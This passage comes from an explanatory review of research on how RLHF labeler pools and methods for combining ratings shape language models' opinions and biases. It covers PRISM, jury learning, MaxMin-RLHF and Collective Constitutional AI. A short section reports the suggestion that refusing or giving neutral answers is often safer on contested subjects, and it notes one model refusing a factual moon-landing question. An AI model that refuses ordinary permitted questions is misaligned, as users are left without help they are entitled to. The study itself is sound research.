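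An earlier Anthropic study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), tested an Anthropic model on 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The labelers were mainly North Americans whose demographics, according to the paper, roughly matched the US census. If the labelers were the main cause of this resemblance, more training on their choices should have changed it, but the researchers found that varying the amount of RLHF had no strong effect. The mostly English pretraining text is at least as good an explanation.

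Reward models add errors of their own, because a reward model usually starts as a language model and keeps some of its biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma rated versions of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap shrank as they added comparisons, but it took roughly 100,000 to bring Gemma and Llama together, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many. The same labels can thus produce different reward models, and a small set of labels may not override the base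 model's biases.

Reward models can develop a political lean even when their training data contain no explicit politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on truthfulness data after removing political content. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further. Labelers' political preferences probably did not cause this result.

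Measurements of reward models do not all agree either. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA and found that they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models. The method may be partly responsible, because Elle converts reward scores into a distribution over answers. If the scores are close together, that distribution is nearly flat and will best match groups whose own answers are most spread out.

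The remaining possible causes are the instructions and the screening. If a model sounds liberal because the company told labelers to reject anything that might offend, replacing the labelers won't help. Screening labelers for agreement with researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, would be a selection effect, but a demographic quota wouldn't correct it, because people of any background can pass or fail. Outsiders can't separate these causes in commercial models. According to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major developers virtually stopped reporting their labelers' backgrounds and training after 2022.

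### Training on different groups' ratings

A direct test is to train the same model on labels from different people and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender. The ratings covered five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (whether the answer recognized the user's feelings). They used a model without safety filters to write the answers so that some would be offensive.

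The researchers then tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants, using equal numbers of ratings from each side. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

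Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

Relative to the overall effect of tuning, the differences between groups are larger for emotional awareness than for toxicity. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, and the difference between tuning on women's ratings and tuning on men's is about a seventh of that. For emotional awareness, tuning on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083, and the differences between groups are more than half of that. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote did, so the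 rule for combining ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender.

This is the best evidence here that changing the raters changes the model, but it doesn't show that liberal or white raters produce better models. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had, so the groups apparently applied different standards. GPT-4o-mini's scores also reflect a particular standard. Ali and colleagues checked it against two experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement, but a model tuned on Black participants' ratings might please Black users and still score lower with GPT-4o-mini. To settle this, the groups would have to rate the tuned models.

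It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from group membership. People within each group disagreed a lot, and there were only 138 Black participants, who gave at most 690 ratings of each quality. The seven models gave similar results, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on one model. But all seven learned from the same sets of ratings, so other raters from the same groups might not produce the effect again. Randomly chosen sets of raters would probably also lead to somewhat different models, and measuring those differences would give a baseline for judging effects of 0.03 to 0.05.

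The experiment also differs from commercial RLHF. Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model or reinforcement learning. All the prompts were about gender, a topic on which men and women might be especially likely to differ. The models' safety training had been removed, so the experiment could change them more than it could change a finished product.

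### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected feedback from a much wider group of people. Earlier feedback data came from narrow labeler pools and lacked information about who the labelers were, and PRISM was meant to fix both problems. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Each rating comes with an anonymized profile of the person who gave it. Ghafouri and colleagues later found many inconsistent ratings in the dataset.

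Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations, two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

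PRISM's samples from Britain and the United States, of about 300 people each, roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues balanced the number of participants across world regions and, where possible, between men and women. PRISM as a whole is therefore diverse, but only its British and American samples are close to representative.

People's backgrounds affected what they talked about as well as what they liked. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did. When labelers write the prompts as well as judge the answers, as they did at Anthropic in 2022, a narrow pool will also leave subjects out of the training data. The ranking of models changed with the sample too. One of the Llama models fell seven places when the researchers counted only participants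 from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among those from Africa. Some of these moves may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a small group from the American sample and gave everyone the model that this group rated highest on average. Some groups were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. For each draw, they calculated how well the chosen model suited the whole sample and the people the selection had left out, using the model's average rating and the share of people who rated it highest in the opening round. They repeated the exercise for Britain.

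Smaller groups of labelers were more likely to choose a model that suited the population poorly, which supports hiring more labelers, whatever their background. Groups drawn only from men also tended to choose worse models for the American population than groups drawn from everyone did.

Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models that the whole population rated higher than those chosen by 100 representative people, but non-white people fared worse. One likely reason is that white people are a majority of the sample, so an all-white group measures the majority's preferences with less noise. A developer who checked only the average rating would conclude that the all-white group was better.

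The simulation is better evidence about choosing a model than about training one. Participants chose among 21 finished models, most of which already reflected other people's feedback, and nobody trained a model on the different groups' ratings. RLHF can produce behavior that none of the 21 models shows, so the choice of labelers could have a larger or smaller effect in training than in the simulation. PRISM's participants were also English-speaking crowdworkers, which excluded people who speak no English or would never join a paid research site. The full sample still skewed white, Western and educated.

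Even so, no choice of labelers could have given most people in the American sample their favorite of these models, as long as everyone had to use the same one. The most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared beside three others, and its chance of beating all 20 others would be no higher.

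## Remedies: public input and training that keeps disagreement

A developer who wants a model to serve more kinds of people can change who labels the data (selection) or how training combines the labels (aggregation). Suppose, for example, that labelers choose between answers x and y to the same prompt. Members of group A choose x 90% of the time and members of group B 20%. If 70% of the labelers are in A and 30% are in B, x is chosen in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of comparisons.

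The usual reward-model formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fitted to these choices, it scores x higher than y by ln(0.69/0.31) ≈ 0.80. A pool of evaluators whose choices split differently would produce a different gap.

| Share of A in the pool | Choices for x | Lead of x over y |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
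| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |

Answer x loses only when A's share falls below about 43%. Selecting different evaluators can change which answer wins, but a single reward still gives everyone the same answer, and most members of one group would have chosen the other one.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model reduces this effect a little. In theory, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting odds of x over y by e^(lead/τ), where τ is the penalty's weight. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and τ is 0.1, a lead of 0.80 makes x about 3,000 times as common as y, while a lead of 0.20 makes it about seven times as common. With a balanced pool, the model would therefore still give y some of the time.

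*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a standard reward model ranks more than two answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that labelers prefer it to another answer. The rule doesn't account for how much a choice matters to someone. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, although the students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

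### Jury learning

Jury learning lets a developer wait until after labeling to decide whose judgments count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual labeler would rate a new comment for toxicity. They combined a language model with a recommender system, which is software of the kind that predicts which films a viewer will like. In their dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments, with five ratings per comment. The person running the system specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws matching juries from the people in the dataset, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and takes the median of these averages.

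The predictions differed from individual labelers' ratings by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The predictions of a standard classifier, which are the same for everyone, were off by 0.90. A version that used labelers' group traits but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from individuals' own ratings. This fits the finding of Orlikowski and colleagues that demographic traits predict little. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset would have supplied, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

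Gordon and colleagues built a toxicity classifier rather than a chatbot, though a developer could in principle use a jury's predicted verdict as a reward. The method also requires a dataset that includes the right people. The moderators gave non-binary people 31.5 times their usual representation, so predictions about relatively few labelers could sway many verdicts.

### Reward models that record disagreement

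A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer a has a mean score μ_a and a spread σ_a, and the probability that a labeler prefers a to b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as who the labeler was, affects how people judge the answer.

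The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 data, where labelers had judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which, so the method had detected the hidden difference. A second version of the method gave lower percentages (63%, 53% and 41%) that also fell on the mixed data, so the drop is more informative than the level.

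The researchers then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, at the first percentile, to penalize answers that would rate badly under some standard. They tested this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the better of the two cautious versions. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. However, the hidden difference here was in the labeling instructions, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

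In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use a small set of weighted reward models that may disagree with one another. If 69% of labelers prefer one answer to another, the reward models that prefer it should have 69% of the total weight. They train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. A developer can then train a language model on each reward model and show users several answers, let users choose a language model, or pick one at random according to the weights.

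On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the labelers' vote shares better than any single fixed ranking could. This is a fairly weak test, because a fixed ranking predicts that everyone will choose x. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts that 69% will choose x in the example, and the minority's view disappears mainly in the later training. Several reward models are useful because each can guide a different language model. Halpern and colleagues only approximated that step, by having each reward model rank 100 sampled answers per prompt.

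### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF keeps a single language model but trains it to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. If the model in the example always shows x, members of A get the answer they prefer 90% of the time and members of B 20% of the time. If it shows x half the time, both groups get their preferred answer 50% of the time, and no other mixture is better for the worse-off group. However, the average in the pool that is 70% A falls from 69% to 50%.

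Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *MaxMin-RLHF*:

1. Assign each labeler to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labelers assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. During reinforcement learning, find the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjust the language model to raise it, with the usual penalty for changing too much.

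They tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices less accurately as that group's share shrank. Its accuracy for that group fell from 70.4% when the groups were equal in size to 42.0% when the other group was ten times as large. For three such experiments, the table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by the smaller group's preferences.

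| Training | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. Balancing the pool raised the smaller group's result by 7 to 8 points, and changing the aggregation rule added another 2 to 8. Selection therefore mattered about as much as aggregation. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

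MaxMin-RLHF also depends on selection because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated one of the original experiments, in which a majority wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. Their alternative uses the whole dataset to learn features that all groups share, and only the weights on those features differ by group. The bound on the estimation error then shrinks as the whole dataset grows, rather than as the group grows. The method beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate, with the clearest gains when the minority was small.

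A more basic difficulty is deciding which group is worst off, because comparisons reveal only the gap between two answers' scores. In the example, x leads by 2.20 for group A and trails by 1.39 for group B, but the data don't determine where zero lies for each group. If y scores zero for both, showing x lowers B's score below zero, so the MaxMin rule always picks y. If x scores zero for both, the rule always picks x. Mukherjee and colleagues recognize this problem and restrict the form of the rewards so that groups can be compared mathematically, but this doesn't establish that a point of reward is worth the same to each group.

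### When to keep disagreement

Methods that protect groups must first identify them. Halpern and colleagues object that people with identical recorded traits can disagree sharply, that a person's preferences vary with context, and that narrow groups have too little data. MaxMin-RLHF groups labelers automatically, without demographic categories, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups and assume that each labeler always belongs to the same one.

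For factual questions, averaging labelers' judgments may be better than preserving their disagreement. If 30% of labelers wrongly think a dosage is safe, a chatbot shouldn't call it safe 30% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden influences on labelers are only random errors of the same kind for every answer, a standard reward model ranks the answers by their average value. In Coyne's terms, labelers here provide evidence but have no authority, so a mistaken minority has no claim to be represented.

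Noise can also look like disagreement. The 69% in the example could come from two opposed groups, or from a uniform population in which everyone wavers and picks x 69% of the time. Vote shares for one pair of answers would be the same in both cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that many labelers contradict themselves. Small samples make this worse, because four labelers drawn from an evenly divided population will be unanimous one time in eight. Developers could separate wavering from disagreement by giving some labelers the same comparison twice.

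Perhaps a chatbot should not reproduce disagreement, even when it is real. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects. They also prove that a developer can remove reward models far from the general view with a limited loss of accuracy. Without some restriction of this kind, a rule that protects the least satisfied group could give the most influence to people with extreme demands.

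### Collective Constitutional AI

Another approach is to ask the public for principles instead of comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers write a list of principles called a constitution, and an AI system uses it to judge which of two answers is better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than relying on crowdworkers' opaque choices, because the public can read and debate the principles. But Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology, tried letting members of the public write them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

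The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. It wasn't matched on race because the survey company didn't track it. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

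Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then ranked each statement s by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates penalizes statements that one group dislikes. The larger group had 708 members and the smaller 386. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller agreed with a statement, about 76% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.38. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. The resulting cutoff was 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

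*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two voting groups, but not minorities scattered across both. If 5% of each group rejected a principle and everyone else agreed, it would score 0.90 and easily be included.

Finally, the researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior.

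The public model was less biased than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The drop was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues also call them equivalent in harmlessness, though they report a barely statistically significant gap of 22 Elo points in favor of Anthropic's constitution, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the raters' comparisons.

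Public input didn't move the model's political opinions left or right. On OpinionQA, the survey test from Santurkar and colleagues, the public model matched every ideological group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

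The experiment changed who wrote the principles, but an AI still applied them and decided what "unbiased" meant in each case and which principle took priority when two conflicted. People who agree on an abstract principle may disagree about how to apply it, so the broad agreement on Polis may overstate how much participants would have agreed about actual answers. Both models also used the same human labels for helpfulness, so the public constitution replaced only part of the labelers' role.

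The researchers still made many of the choices, including the population, the opening statements, the moderation, the cutoff, the rewording and the equal weighting of all principles. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Asking people about answers

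OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably differ, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public document describing how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

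Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The survey broadened OpenAI's sources of advice, but the company's internal reviewers still decided which changes to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that models may produce political content for a broad audience, declined to allow political content tailored to particular groups, and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants. It focused on preferences most of them shared and left disagreement among them to future work.

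The answers that people compare also matter. OpenAI deliberately generated three of the four answers to express different opinions, but developers usually sample answers from a model, and those samples may hardly differ. In the example, if a model produces only slight variations of x, group B never gets to choose y, and changing the labeler pool cannot reveal that group B prefers it.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers that reflected different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. But almost all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled sets of four answers from one model, on average only 15% of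 the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

They then tried to train models towards particular values using prompts from PRISM, the broad feedback dataset described earlier. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat the untuned models only about as often as chance would predict. Those fine-tuned on more varied answers won roughly 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both stood in for the labelers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from varied answers, but not whether people would like the resulting models.

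Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, used the same approach to build the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers from the five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can study disagreement.

### Use in deployed models

Some public input has reached products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, so changes from the survey probably affect its deployed models indirectly. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, which came from its Collective Constitutional AI work.

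The papers on jury learning, distributional reward models and MaxMin-RLHF report only experiments. No major developer appears to have said publicly that it uses any of these methods in a deployed model in 2026, but some may use them without saying so, since companies disclose little about this part of training.
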